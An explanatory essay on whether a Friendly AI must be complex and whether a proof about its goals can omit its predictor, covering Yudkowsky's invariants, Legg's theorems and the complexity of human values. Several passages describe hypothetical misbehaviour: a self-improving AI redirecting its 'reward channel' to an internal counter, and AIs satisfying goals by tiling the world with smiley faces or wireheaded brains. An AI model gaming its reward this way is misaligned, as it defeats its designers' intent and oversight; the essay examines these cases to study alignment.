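# Must a Friendly AI be complex, and can a proof about its goals leave out its complicated parts?

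## What would a proof that an AI is Friendly prove?

A Friendly AI is an artificial intelligence that reliably pursues goals good for people. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applied it to every AI that can make real-world plans to achieve its goals, including systems that redesign themselves until they far exceed human ability. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI stays limited or holds false beliefs. In his view, safety had to come from the AI's goals and the mechanisms that preserve them, and he and a few others came to hope for a mathematical proof that these mechanisms would keep working.

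Their case for proof rested partly on a low opinion of human judgement. Michael Wilson, an AI developer who shared much of the institute's position, expressed this opinion in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (2005), a post to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the range of a human mind.) He wrote that people who feel confident that something will work, but have no technical argument for why, are usually wrong. He added that an AI's goals will change in highly unpredictable ways unless the designers constrain them strongly.

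### Proofs about programs

A formal proof about a program is a chain of logical steps that leads from the program's text to a statement about all its possible runs. The exact statement is the specification. Take a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
i = 0; total = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1; total = total + i
```

The specification requires that, for every whole number n from 0 upwards, the program stops with total equal to n(n + 1)/2. Running it on a thousand values of n would check only those thousand cases. A proof covers every case by using an invariant, a property that stays true through every step or change of a system. For this loop, the invariant is that total equals i(i + 1)/2 and i does not exceed n.

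The invariant holds at the start, where i and total are both 0. If it holds when i is some k below n, one more pass raises i to k + 1 and total to k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1), which equals (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, so the invariant still holds. Because i grows by one on each pass, the loop must stop, and it can stop only when i equals n. At that point, the invariant with n in place of i is the specification.

The proof would still be valid if the programmer had meant to add only the even numbers and had written the wrong specification. It also assumes that the computer adds correctly and has room for large numbers. Both points apply to Friendly AI on a larger scale.

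Programs of practical size are far harder to treat this way, and one common answer is to keep the critical part small. Hines (2009), in *prediction markets*, gave the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel. Such a kernel is a small component meant to assure safety even though the system around it contains untrusted code. He also mentioned a nuclear power plant's shutdown system, which had only about 6,000 lines of code.

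### Predictor and planner

An AI that pursues a goal must do at least two things. Its predictor estimates what would follow from each possible action. Its planner uses those estimates to rank the actions by how well they serve the goal, then picks one.

Yudkowsky used the example of a sponge to show how actions depend on both goals and beliefs. A mind that wants a wet sponge and knows that water wets sponges will put the sponge in water. A mind with the same goal that falsely believes fire wets sponges will set the sponge on fire. A mind that wants a burnt sponge and believes that water burns sponges will also put the sponge in water. Someone who sees only the action therefore cannot infer the goal, since a strange action may come from a strange goal or a mistaken prediction.

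Yudkowsky also gave a numerical example. Action A has a desirability of 23.75 and leaving it undone has 8.94, so the system chooses A, whose advantage is the difference, 14.81. If an event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E inherits 83% of that advantage, about 12.29. The planner only has to compare, subtract and multiply. The 83% comes from the predictor, which may need a great deal of knowledge about the world to get it right. Most of the hope for a manageable proof rests on the planner being so much simpler than the predictor. Yudkowsky did warn readers not to take this neat separation as a picture of a real AI's thoughts, and a working system may not divide so cleanly.

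### Content and structure

A system can be excellent at keeping and pursuing a goal that nobody should have given it. The people who worked on Friendly AI therefore separated Friendliness content, the question of which goals the AI should have, from Friendliness structure, the design that makes it keep and pursue whatever goals it has. In 2005, Wilson used this distinction to class disputes over whether an AI should carry out the collective volition of humankind, maximise pleasure, or promote "joy, choice and growth" as disputes about content, because they concern what people want and don't settle how to build it. He was quite sceptical of Yudkowsky's ideas about content but supported his work on structure.

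The terms had changed slightly by then. In 2001 Yudkowsky had distinguished three tasks: building an AI that makes a given decision correctly (content), one that can learn Friendliness (acquisition), and one that wants to learn it (structure). He thought acquisition was probably the hardest in absolute terms, but he expected anyone who could build a dangerously intelligent AI to have solved most of it in the process. Structure was the problem specific to Friendly AI. Wilson's version is broader, since it applies to a system with any goal.

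Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher and frequent critic of Yudkowsky's programme, made much the same division. In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), he asked how an AI could keep its initial goals while revising itself beyond its creators' understanding, and observed that part of this problem has nothing to do with Friendliness or any other particular goal. The division is useful but imperfect because, as Wilson conceded, some of the things people would want from a Friendly AI need extra theory before anyone can describe or verify them.

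### What Yudkowsky wanted to prove

An early version of the target appears in *A conversation on Friendliness* (Metaqualia, 2004), a chat log that a pseudonymous SL4 member posted with his own comments. In the log, Yudkowsky proposes to start from a well-specified abstract invariant and construct a process that obeys it deductively, "not probabilistically". Any new version of itself that the process builds must provably obey the same invariant. He adds that mathematical proof can maintain an invariant only over parts of reality that the system controls almost deterministically, "such as your own transistors".

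The fullest statement came the following January. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, defined Friendliness, in the technical sense, as an invariant which one can prove that a recursively self-improving optimiser obeys. An optimiser is a system that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure; a recursively self-improving one turns that ability on its own design, and then uses the improved design for the next round. He split the work into four problems:

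1. Specify a class of invariants such that it is possible to prove that a recursively self-improving optimiser stays within them.
2. Given an invariant of this kind, design an optimiser that proves of itself that it follows the invariant.
3. Devise a framework and a formal protocol for translating a human intention, such as carrying out the collective volition of humankind, into an invariant.
4. "Intend something good."

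Problems 1 and 2 concern structure, and problem 4 concerns content. Problem 3 connects the two. Yudkowsky noted that problem 3 constrains problem 1, because the permitted invariants must be able to express whatever the translation produces.

He also showed how a proof could be valid but worthless. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that acts to maximise a reward signal. Suppose someone builds a physically possible, self-improving version and proves that it will always maximise its "reward channel", by which the designer means a big green button on the machine. The AI might alter the channel so that the term refers to an internal counter, which it can easily raise. The theorem would still hold because the counter fits the formal definition, but the designer would have gained nothing. The even-number example has the same problem, though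 with far less serious consequences.

Yudkowsky's answer to this danger relied only partly on proof. He wanted the AI to check its own code against the invariant, and also to check the invariant against its programmers. He wanted near certainty about the transistors, but he would have settled for something like 90% probability on the check against the programmers. He said he was still trying to work out how to do that check.

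Five years later, Yudkowsky narrowed the public claim. *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (Goertzel, 2010), a blog post, had seemed to treat the programme as an attempt to prove what an AI would do to the world. Yudkowsky objected in a comment, which Goertzel then worked into the text, that the proof would cover only events inside the computer's processor, and hence only the AI's own thought processes. It would show roughly that the AI tries to maximise a certain goal function given its beliefs, and that it preserves this whole property, including the tendency to preserve it, as it modifies itself. Goertzel called such a system "internally Friendly", and thought that proving good physical outcomes would be even harder.

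In symbols, the simplest reading of the first half is this. Let U be the goal function, b the AI's beliefs (the estimates of its predictor), and A the set of actions it considers. The planner meets the specification if the action a* that it picks satisfies

E_b[U | a*] ≥ E_b[U | a] for every a in A,

where E_b[U | a] is the average value of U that the beliefs b assign to taking action a. The second half requires every later version of the program to meet the same specification, and self-modification makes that a hard requirement in its own right.

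The formula takes b as given. The inequality doesn't require b to be accurate or depend on how the system arrived at it, so the machine that burns a sponge in order to wet it still satisfies the inequality. The target is therefore to prove a conditional guarantee of the form "if this part meets these conditions, the whole behaves this way", which is much less than most people expect from the phrase "provably Friendly".

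These texts all state an aim, but none offers the proof. Wilson reported in 2005 that the aim looked probably achievable for a system with unbounded computing power. He thought the critical open question was whether anyone could find a design that met the requirements and also ran on real hardware, and he knew of nobody else working on it.

### The dispute, and three senses of "complex"

Some people argue that an AI able to pursue goals in the real world must be too complicated for anyone to prove anything useful about it. Others argue that the proof only needs to cover what the AI does with its predictions, and can leave out the complicated processes that produce them.

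Richard Loosemore argued the sceptical side on SL4 through the autumn of 2005. He remarked that "proofs are for mathematicians", and compared a proof about an AGI's behaviour to a proof that no tree could ever naturally evolve a red smiley face on every leaf. Wilson (2005) replied in *Loosemore's Proposal* that an AGI open to formal verification would simply be more like software than like an organism. The two men were partly arguing about different things, because "complex" has at least three senses in this debate and an argument that is sound for one may fail for another.

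Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has a very small K, since a one-line program prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Matt Mahoney, another SL4 contributor, was using this sense of complexity when he put the definition of Friendly AI at about 10^17 bits. In *to-do list for strong, nice AI*, Mahoney (2009) was answering a correspondent who called that impossible and hoped for something nearer 10^5. Both figures concern content, the description of what people want, not the planner.

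The best-known theorem on the sceptical side comes from Legg's *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). It shows that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, the mathematical analysis of prediction algorithms is limited by Gödel incompleteness, the existence of true statements that a given set of axioms cannot prove. Nintil's *on the possible futility of friendly ai research* concludes from this that the first superintelligence will probably appear by luck rather than careful design. This conclusion goes well beyond the theorem, which is about the description length of predictors.

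A system's structural complexity depends on how many parts it has and how much they interact. In a discussion of emergence, the philosopher David Chalmers gave the example of a program in COBOL, an old language for business software. He wrote that the low-level circuits may be simple, and that all the complexity of the high-level behaviour comes from the "kludgy" organisation that the programming imposes on them. A large payroll system is complex in this sense, yet a clerk with the pay scales can predict what it will print. The program that merely prints a stored record of coin tosses has an enormous K but almost no structure.

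Loosemore was concerned with the remaining sense, behaviour that is hard to foresee. *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005) capitalises "Complex" to distinguish it from "merely complicated". He meant systems of many simple, adapting, interacting units whose global regularities do not appear to be derivable from the local rules. His example was Conway's Life, a grid on which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The rules fit into two sentences, so K is tiny, yet they produce travelling shapes called gliders and "guns" that emit them. Loosemore maintained that no function will ever take the rules as input and return a list of all such forms. Wilson quoted Goertzel's milder definition of unpredictable emergence, in which the behaviour can be predicted from the parts in principle, but the computation is extremely difficult in practice.

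Loosemore inferred that if working AGIs are Complex, absolute guarantees of Friendliness are impossible. His example, Conway's Game of Life, isn't enough to show this. It may be impossible to derive every pattern in Life, but anyone can prove that a glider on an otherwise empty grid moves one cell diagonally every four steps. We can therefore prove something about a system even if we can't foresee everything about it. Wilson relied on this when he wrote that a system could be Complex in some respects and not in others.

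Loosemore came close to granting this. In a second message under the same title a day later, Loosemore (2005) allowed that the core reasoning rules Yudkowsky favoured might well be as predictable as a conventional program. He expected the Complexity to be in the parts that learn from the world and connect internal symbols to outside things, and so largely in the predictor. But he thought it would spread, because in his experience adding adaptive parts of that kind changed the behaviour of the whole system. He challenged the other side to show him a working AI in which this did not happen.

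## Must a Friendly AI be a complex program?

Loosemore argued from his experience with adaptive systems. Two other arguments that a Friendly AI must be complex are more exact, and both use Kolmogorov complexity (K). Legg's incompleteness result rests on a simpler theorem, that a predictor that can predict every moderately complex sequence must have a high K. Yudkowsky has long argued that human values also have a high K, so an AI that serves them cannot have a simple goal. Both arguments are largely sound, but they show less than they seem to about the program that somebody would have to write and verify.

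### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Legg studied endless sequences of 0s and 1s. A sequence is computable if some program prints it one symbol after another, and the length of the shortest such program is the sequence's K. Legg's predictors are programs that take any finite string of 0s and 1s and always return a 0 or a 1 as a guess at the next symbol. He allowed them unlimited time, memory and data.

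He also set a low standard for success. A predictor p learns to predict the sequence x₁x₂x₃… if there is some number m such that

p(x₁…xₖ) = xₖ₊₁ for every k ≥ m.

The predictor may make any number of mistakes before that point, and nobody has to know when the mistakes will end.

By this standard, a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. Suppose a sequence starts with the results of a million coin tosses and continues with zeros forever. Its K is about a million bits, but a predictor that always predicts 0 learns it, because it makes no mistakes after the tosses end. The difficulty arises only when one predictor has to learn every sequence of a certain kind.

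Legg used p itself to construct a sequence that p cannot learn. The first symbol is the opposite of what p guesses when given the empty string. Each later symbol is the opposite of what p guesses when given all the symbols before it. The resulting sequence is computable, and p guesses every symbol wrong.

Suppose a predictor always repeats the last symbol, and guesses 0 when there is no last symbol. Its first guess is 0, so a sequence chosen to make every guess wrong starts with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next symbol is 0. It then guesses 0, so the next symbol is 1. The result is 101010…, which a very short program can print, but the predictor gets every symbol wrong. Someone could add a rule for alternating sequences, but a different sequence would then defeat the improved predictor.

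The program that prints the defeating sequence needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for feeding the symbols back and flipping the guesses. If those instructions take c bits, then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

where ω is the defeating sequence and K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as p. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence hardly more complex than itself. Adding chance to the predictor doesn't help. If p gives probabilities instead of definite guesses, the same construction can estimate them and write down the less probable symbol each time, and p will then do no better than a coin toss.

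### Why a general predictor must be long

Let Cₙ be the set of all computable sequences with a K of at most n, and let Pₙ be the set of predictors that learn every sequence in Cₙ. Legg's Theorem 4.3 is that any predictor in Pₙ has a K of at least about n. The proof takes three steps:

1. For any p in Pₙ, the flipping construction gives a sequence ω that p never learns, with K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.
2. Since p learns everything in Cₙ, ω cannot be in Cₙ, so K(ω) > n.
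3. Therefore n < K(p) + c, which means K(p) > n − c.

The constant c is the same for every predictor and every n, so it becomes negligible as n grows. A predictor for all sequences of up to a million bits must have a K of about a million bits.

Legg also showed that the bound is nearly exact, by describing a predictor in Pₙ with a K only slightly above n. The predictor contains h, the number of programs of n bits or fewer that print forever. To guess symbol k + 1, it runs all the programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols. It then takes the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the sequence so far, and returns that program's next symbol. As the sequence grows, it rules out the wrong programs, and from some point on every guess is right.

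Nearly all of this predictor's complexity is in h, a number of up to about n bits. The rest is a short loop that is much the same for every n. The predictor therefore has a high K but very little structural complexity. Theorem 4.3 establishes only a minimum length, which one long constant is enough to meet, so it cannot show that a powerful predictor must have many interacting parts. It also doesn't show that the predictor's behaviour is hard to foresee in Loosemore's sense.

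### Why no proof can certify a very general predictor

The number h is easy to define but, in general, impossible to compute, because no method can decide for every program whether it will go on printing forever. Someone could have the right value of h and be unable to show that it was right. Theorem 7.1 establishes a general limit of this kind. Take any formal system F (a set of axioms and rules of proof) that is consistent and can express statements of the form "p is in Pₙ". There is then a number m such that, for every n above m, Pₙ contains predictors, but F cannot prove that any particular one of them is in Pₙ.

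Legg modelled his proof on Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It resembles the old puzzle about "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words", a phrase that seems to describe the number in under twenty words. The argument runs as follows:

1. Write a program s that goes through all the proofs in F, one by one, until it finds a proof that some predictor is in Pₙ. It then prints that predictor and stops.
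2. The program s contains the axioms and rules of F and a search loop, which together take a fixed number of bits, a. It also contains the number n, which takes at most about 2 log₂ n bits.
3. If s ever stops, it has printed a predictor p, so s is itself a description of p, and K(p) is at most about a + 2 log₂ n.
4. But p is in Pₙ, so Theorem 4.3 requires K(p) > n − c.
5. Both can hold only while n < a + c + 2 log₂ n. Since n grows much faster than its logarithm, this fails for every large n. For those values s never stops, and so F contains no such proof.

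The threshold depends on F and on the programming language used to measure K. If a and c totaled 980 bits, for example, the contradiction would begin at n = 1,000, because 2 log₂ 1,000 is just under 20. Legg estimated that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices, though he didn't show a calculation. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, or about two lines of text, so the limit would apply even at modest values of n.

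He also applied both theorems to agents that act to maximise reward, because such agents must predict which actions will bring reward. He argued that very powerful agents must be complex and that mathematics cannot discover extremely powerful ones. He expected work on very general prediction to become mainly experimental at some point.

However, Theorem 7.1 applies only to proofs that a program eventually predicts every sequence with a K of up to n. It doesn't rule out proofs of other facts about the same program, such as how much memory it uses or which other programs can read its output. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to a conditional guarantee about a planner, because such a guarantee doesn't include the claim that the predictor belongs to Pₙ.

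### A short predictor for everything that can be computed in time

Legg's paper also contains a result that points the other way. Lemma 6.2 describes one short program that learns every sequence that some program can compute reasonably quickly. The speed requirement is generous, since the generating program only has to print its nth symbol before it has taken 2ⁿ steps, from some point on.

After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of n bits or fewer for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It keeps those that have printed at least n + 1 symbols and whose first n match the data, picks the first of them in a fixed order, and returns its next symbol. Once n is large enough, the program that generates the sequence is always among those kept. Only finitely many programs come before it in the order, and each is eventually eliminated or keeps giving the same answers as the generating program. From then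 on, the predictor makes no mistakes. Its length is constant, however complex the sequence is.

This is consistent with Theorem 4.3, because the flipping construction still produces a simple sequence that this predictor fails to predict. But printing that sequence requires running the predictor for every bit, which takes far more than 2ⁿ steps. As Legg pointed out, the sequences that make general prediction complex therefore all take extremely long to compute. He added that the result would still hold if one replaced 2ⁿ with an even faster-growing function, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

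Lemma 6.2 is also an ordinary mathematical proof that a particular predictor succeeds on an enormous class of sequences. Nintil's inference from Legg's paper to a superintelligence built by luck therefore needs the further premise that a superintelligence must also predict the sequences that take an extreme amount of computation to generate.

In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard argued that nothing in our universe requires this. He used the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history. Since 2ⁿ exceeds that figure for every n above 400, no physical process could have used up the time limit in Lemma 6.2. Hibbard concluded that the lemma defines an elegant universal predictor for the physical world. His conclusion relies on Legg's low standard of success, under which the predictor's mistakes may take an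 extremely long time to end.

The amount of computation required is a more serious problem. To guess the 200th symbol, the predictor may have to run about 2²⁰⁰ programs for 2²⁰⁰ steps each, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ steps in all. This is more than Lloyd's total for the whole history of the universe. Hibbard acknowledged that nobody could run the predictor. He left open whether one efficient enough to build could learn everything the universe can generate.

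### Does limited computing time bring the complexity back?

Legg remarked that his results carry over to measures of complexity that count computing time, provided that flipping one bit takes little computation. This alone doesn't show that a fast predictor must be long, because a measure that combines length and time can be high for a predictor that is either long or slow. The predictor of Lemma 6.2 reaches a high value by being slow.

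The flipping construction gives a more definite answer if we bound program length and running time separately. Suppose p takes at most T steps per guess. Then the program that prints p's defeating sequence takes only slightly more than T steps per symbol and is only c bits longer than p. Now suppose p learns every sequence that a program of up to n bits can print at that speed. The defeating program is fast enough, but p doesn't learn its sequence, so the program must be longer than n bits. Therefore p must be longer than n − c bits.

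So complexity matters again when time is short. A predictor that works about as fast as the processes it must predict has to be roughly as long as the longest of their programs. This refers to the length of the fast program itself, since a shorter program might make the same guesses too slowly to be useful. Chess roughly illustrates the tradeoff between length and time. A program that searches every line of play to the end needs only a few pages of code, but it would not finish choosing its first move in any practical amount of time. Programs that play well within minutes rely on a lot of stored knowledge about positions.

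The theorems leave the question open between these extremes. They don't establish how much extra time a short predictor needs, and they assume that it must learn every sequence in the class, though a real environment may contain only a small, regular selection of them. Legg suggested that progress would probably require restricting both the sequences and the predictors and considering how quickly a predictor learns, but he warned that this made the analysis much more difficult.

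Hibbard pointed out that real environments can produce these defeating sequences, because in markets, war and politics, other agents observe our predictions and benefit when we are wrong. He modelled this as a game in which an "evader" sees the predictor's past guesses and tries to produce a symbol the predictor won't guess. He proved that whichever side has enough computing power to simulate all its possible opponents can always win in the end. He also ran experiments with simple programs that stored the opponent's past behaviour in tables. A program's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one side eventually took all the resources and kept them, unless both sides made random moves often enough.

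These experiments measured table size in one small game, so they provide little evidence about the length of a general predictor. But they suggest that the hard cases depend on who the opponent is and how much computing power each side has. A weather predictor doesn't face an opponent that reads its forecasts and does the opposite.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) measures the complexity in a given source of data instead of in all possible sequences. For each program that can model the data within a time limit T, the method adds the program's length to the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help. The length of the program with the smallest total is the "epiplexity" of the data, the structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The remaining bits in that total are the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to such an observer. Fair coin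 tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program models them as well as any other.

Epiplexity depends on both the data and the time limit, so the length of the model that a practical predictor needs is partly an empirical question. The predictor can also learn this model, whereas Theorem 4.3 is about the program before any learning. Legg's predictor receives the entire past of the sequence with every guess, so whatever it can learn from the past adds nothing to its K. The extra length that his theorem requires is, in his words, "special information which cannot be learnt just through observing the sequence". The case for complex values also depends on the distinction between a program before and after learning, but there observation can supply the missing information.

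### Human values as a long description

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which raises the probability of any outcome its user can define. The user's mother is inside a burning building, and the user is in a wheelchair and can't go in after her. The device doesn't understand English, so the user defines the goal as getting her as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

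The list of corrections keeps growing, because the user also cares about her health, her state of mind and her friends, and would rather not lose the family dog. Yudkowsky concluded that a finite description would cover all the judgements a person would make, but that it would not be short. He wrote that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality".

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to create, states the thesis more exactly. It concerns an AI that receives no further information about people after its builders finish it. According to the entry, the goal of such an AI would need to contain a large amount of data for the AI to do acceptably good things. The entry sums this up as "no simple and non-meta solution", where a meta solution is an indirect goal, such as finding out what people want and doing that.

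Arbital divides the case into three claims: human values consist of many independent facts, they don't compress into a simple principle, and they are fragile, meaning that a small omission can destroy most of the value. It supports the first claim with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. An AI that cared only about happiness might promote a little freedom while that was the easiest way to make people happier. With enough power, it would get more happiness by filling the world with brains set permanently to maximum happiness.

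The argument for incompressibility relies mostly on counting. There are far fewer short strings than long ones, so most long strings have no short description. Arbital states that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes could be compressible to 990 bytes. The true proportion is below 1 in 10²³, because saving 10 bytes means saving 80 bits. But this holds for strings picked at random, and human values are the product of evolution and culture. The counting argument therefore gives a reason to distrust any particular simple formula, and the failure of formulas such as "maximise pleasure" gives another, but neither proves that no short description exists.

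Arbital allows that a small Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with perhaps 100 states could in principle identify human values by re-running evolutionary histories until one produced a species much like ours. This would need an unrealistic amount of computing power, and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent races on the way. The entry therefore limits its claim to methods that people could use and would find acceptable. Much as with Legg's theorem, a short program may exist in principle, and the claim of complexity is secure only once we exclude programs that take far too long to run.

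The size of the description is also very uncertain. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so genes contribute at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits to our values. Culture and individual experience would add to this. Mahoney's estimate of 10¹⁷ bits for the definition of Friendly AI is more than ten million times larger than the genetic figure. The thesis requires only that the description be too long and delicate for programmers to write by hand, so it doesn't depend on either number.

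### Can a short program learn them?

Nobody has to write human values by hand if a program can learn them. This is only a weak objection to Yudkowsky, because he recommended the same thing. He summarised *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011) for a conference audience in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). The summary describes Friendly AI as solvable, though not simply, and proposes that an AI should learn human values in detail and inherit them as a basis for further reflection. He had already insisted in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) that programmers should not give a Friendly AI a list of things they personally think are good.

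We therefore need to separate the initial program, which people write, from the system after it has learned. For a program that learns without using random numbers, the two are related by

K(system after learning) ≤ K(initial program) + K(observations) + a small term.

The small term covers details such as how long the learning went on. Suppose, for illustration, that human values take 10⁹ bits to describe in any usable way, and that the initial program has 10⁵ bits. If the system contains the values after learning, nearly all of the 10⁹ bits must have come from its observations. That is about 125 megabytes, much less than the text developers use to train language models. Complex values are therefore compatible with a short initial program, but the system must either become complex or keep consulting people who already are.

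Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a program would learn the right thing. In 2001, Hibbard proposed that fairly simple machines could learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that builders could then fix the result as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build the hard-wired recognition that his plan required. Yudkowsky repeated his objection in *Magical Categories* (2008).

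Better recognition would solve the problem of the smiley faces if the training data distinguished them from people. Arbital raises a more general difficulty. Suppose that an exact description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes and the examples leave 50 of them undetermined. Those 50 bytes might contain the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the happiness, and without it an AI with the other 950 bytes correct could produce nothing of value. More examples of the same kind would not supply the missing bytes. The initial program would need to detect the ambiguity, ask about it, and accept correction afterwards.

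Large language models have since shown how much a system can learn from text. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, asked whether OpenAI's GPT-4 should change people's minds about the difficulty of specifying human values, since it seemed to follow directions and respect moral limits fairly well. He stressed that he wasn't accusing Yudkowsky's institute of predicting that AIs would fail to understand human values. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, writing that his argument was about what an AI would have to want, not what it could predict or understand.

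GPT-4 is good evidence that a learning procedure can extract a great deal of information about human values from data. It doesn't show that the values are simple, because the information is stored in a very large network of learned numbers. Having that information also doesn't determine what an AI will do with it. Its predictor may contain an excellent account of what people want while its planner ranks actions by something else.

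To connect them, the initial program needs a correct rule for directing the planner towards what people want. That rule might be short, but Arbital notes that we don't know a simple rule that would take in observations of people and return their true values. This is Yudkowsky's 2005 problem of translating a human intention into an invariant. A low K doesn't make the problem easy, because a short rule can still be very hard to find.

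The argument from human values therefore establishes that Friendliness content has a high K, given limits on computing time. That complexity may enter through the code, learning or continued contact with people, none of which requires a complicated planner. The inequality that a planner must satisfy has the same form whether the goal function U takes a hundred bits or a billion. But a longer U creates many more chances for error in writing or learning it.

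## Can a system's goals be predictable when its actions are not?

A short planner with exactly the right goal may still do things nobody foresaw, because its choices depend on a predictor that contains more knowledge than its builders have. A proof therefore can't list the AI's actions in advance. But people often know where a process will end without knowing the steps, and chess is the standard example.

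### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a weak player watching Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, play a lesser grandmaster called Mr G. The weak player can only guess the move that he himself thinks best, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either grandmaster. His belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only his forecast of the result. He gives most of the probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won. An enormous number of positions fit that forecast, but a draw or a loss would refute it.

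Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn, and he would predict the same if the friend lived elsewhere and took a different route. The prediction requires him to know the friend's goal, which is for him to catch his flight, and to trust that the friend plans well and knows the city.

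Some readers objected that many things without goals also have a predictable end and an unpredictable path. A contributor to *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, gave the example of coin tosses. Nobody can predict each toss, but 10,000 tosses of a fair coin will produce between 4,900 and 5,100 heads about 95% of the time. Readers commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* itself discussed the ball in a pinball machine.

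These examples show that unpredictable steps are not a sign of intelligence. The forecast about the driver differs from the others because it depends on the driver's goal. If someone closes a road, the driver finds another one, whereas a ball that meets a new obstacle may get stuck. If the driver wanted to go to the beach instead, we would predict that the trip ends there.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. Its programmers couldn't store a good move for every position, because there are far too many. A table of their own preferred moves wouldn't have beaten Kasparov either, since they weren't world champions. They had to give up predicting the program's moves, but they could still be justifiably confident that the moves would satisfy a "non-local criterion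 of optimality", meaning they would tend to steer the game towards positions that the rules count as wins. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that the builders of a general AI must verify what it is trying to do, because they can't verify its behaviour in every situation.

The programmers of such a system have reason for confidence because they wrote the search and know what it looks for, and because they have seen the program play. A proof would mainly strengthen the first reason. It could show that in every possible position the program picks the move that its search rates as most likely to win. Test games can't show this, since a program that plays to win except after one rare sequence of moves would probably pass them all. The proof wouldn't show that the program will win, because a program can look for a win in every position and still lose to a better player.

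Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. If a person could predict all its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter than any person. The argument only rules out predicting every decision, so some decisions may still be predictable. For example, anyone who sees that a strong chess program can give checkmate in one move can predict that it will.

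Yampolskiy accepts that outcomes may be predictable when the steps are not, noting that Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would try to win. He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That would follow only if safety required people to foresee each action. His remark that most paths to any desirable state are unsafe or have bad side effects is a better argument. For example, a driver who cares only about reaching the airport might drive along the pavement. Knowing the goal is therefore enough only if the goal covers everything that matters along the way, which is again the problem of Friendliness content.

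### Does emergence affect the goals?

Deep Blue was conventional software, but the critics on SL4 doubted that a general intelligence could be conventional software too. Goertzel wanted the varied phenomena of mind to emerge in his own AI, Novamente, from as simple a design as possible. Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level, and strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from that level even in principle. Goertzel's kind of emergence is predictable in principle, so it is weak and doesn't rule out a proof about the system's goals.

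Loosemore makes the stronger claim that some regularities are impossible to derive, but failed attempts to derive them can't prove this. As *Emergent Properties* points out, we can never know that a property is unpredictable from a system's parts, only that we can't predict it with our current abilities.

Loosemore also had an argument that didn't rely on strict impossibility. He thought that AI designers took a pattern they wanted in the whole mind, such as weighing evidence by the rules of probability, and assumed that the parts must work the same way. He maintained that in the adaptive systems researchers had studied, the behaviour of the whole usually differed greatly from the local mechanisms. He wrote that an AI that reasoned by probability theory both in its parts and as a whole would be a "freak" among such systems. A design might work well on a few tidy pieces of knowledge and then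 gradually stop working, much as flat tiles fit a small patch of a gently curved surface but can't cover all of it.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove something about goals, because a system's goal is a property of the whole system. If the parts that learn can change how the whole system reasons, they may also change what it aims at. However, in a postscript in Loosemore (2006), *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, Loosemore wrote that he wasn't claiming that such an AI must be Complex, only that the indications were overwhelming.

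Wilson replied that the institute needed much less predictability than its critics assumed. The AI's optimisation targets had to stay within a certain region, but "we don't need specific AI behaviour or cognitive content". He agreed that predicting much more than the targets would be impossible, and he was happy with any amount of emergence within those limits. His method was to restrict how components could interact, so that any combination of rational components in a rational framework would also be rational.

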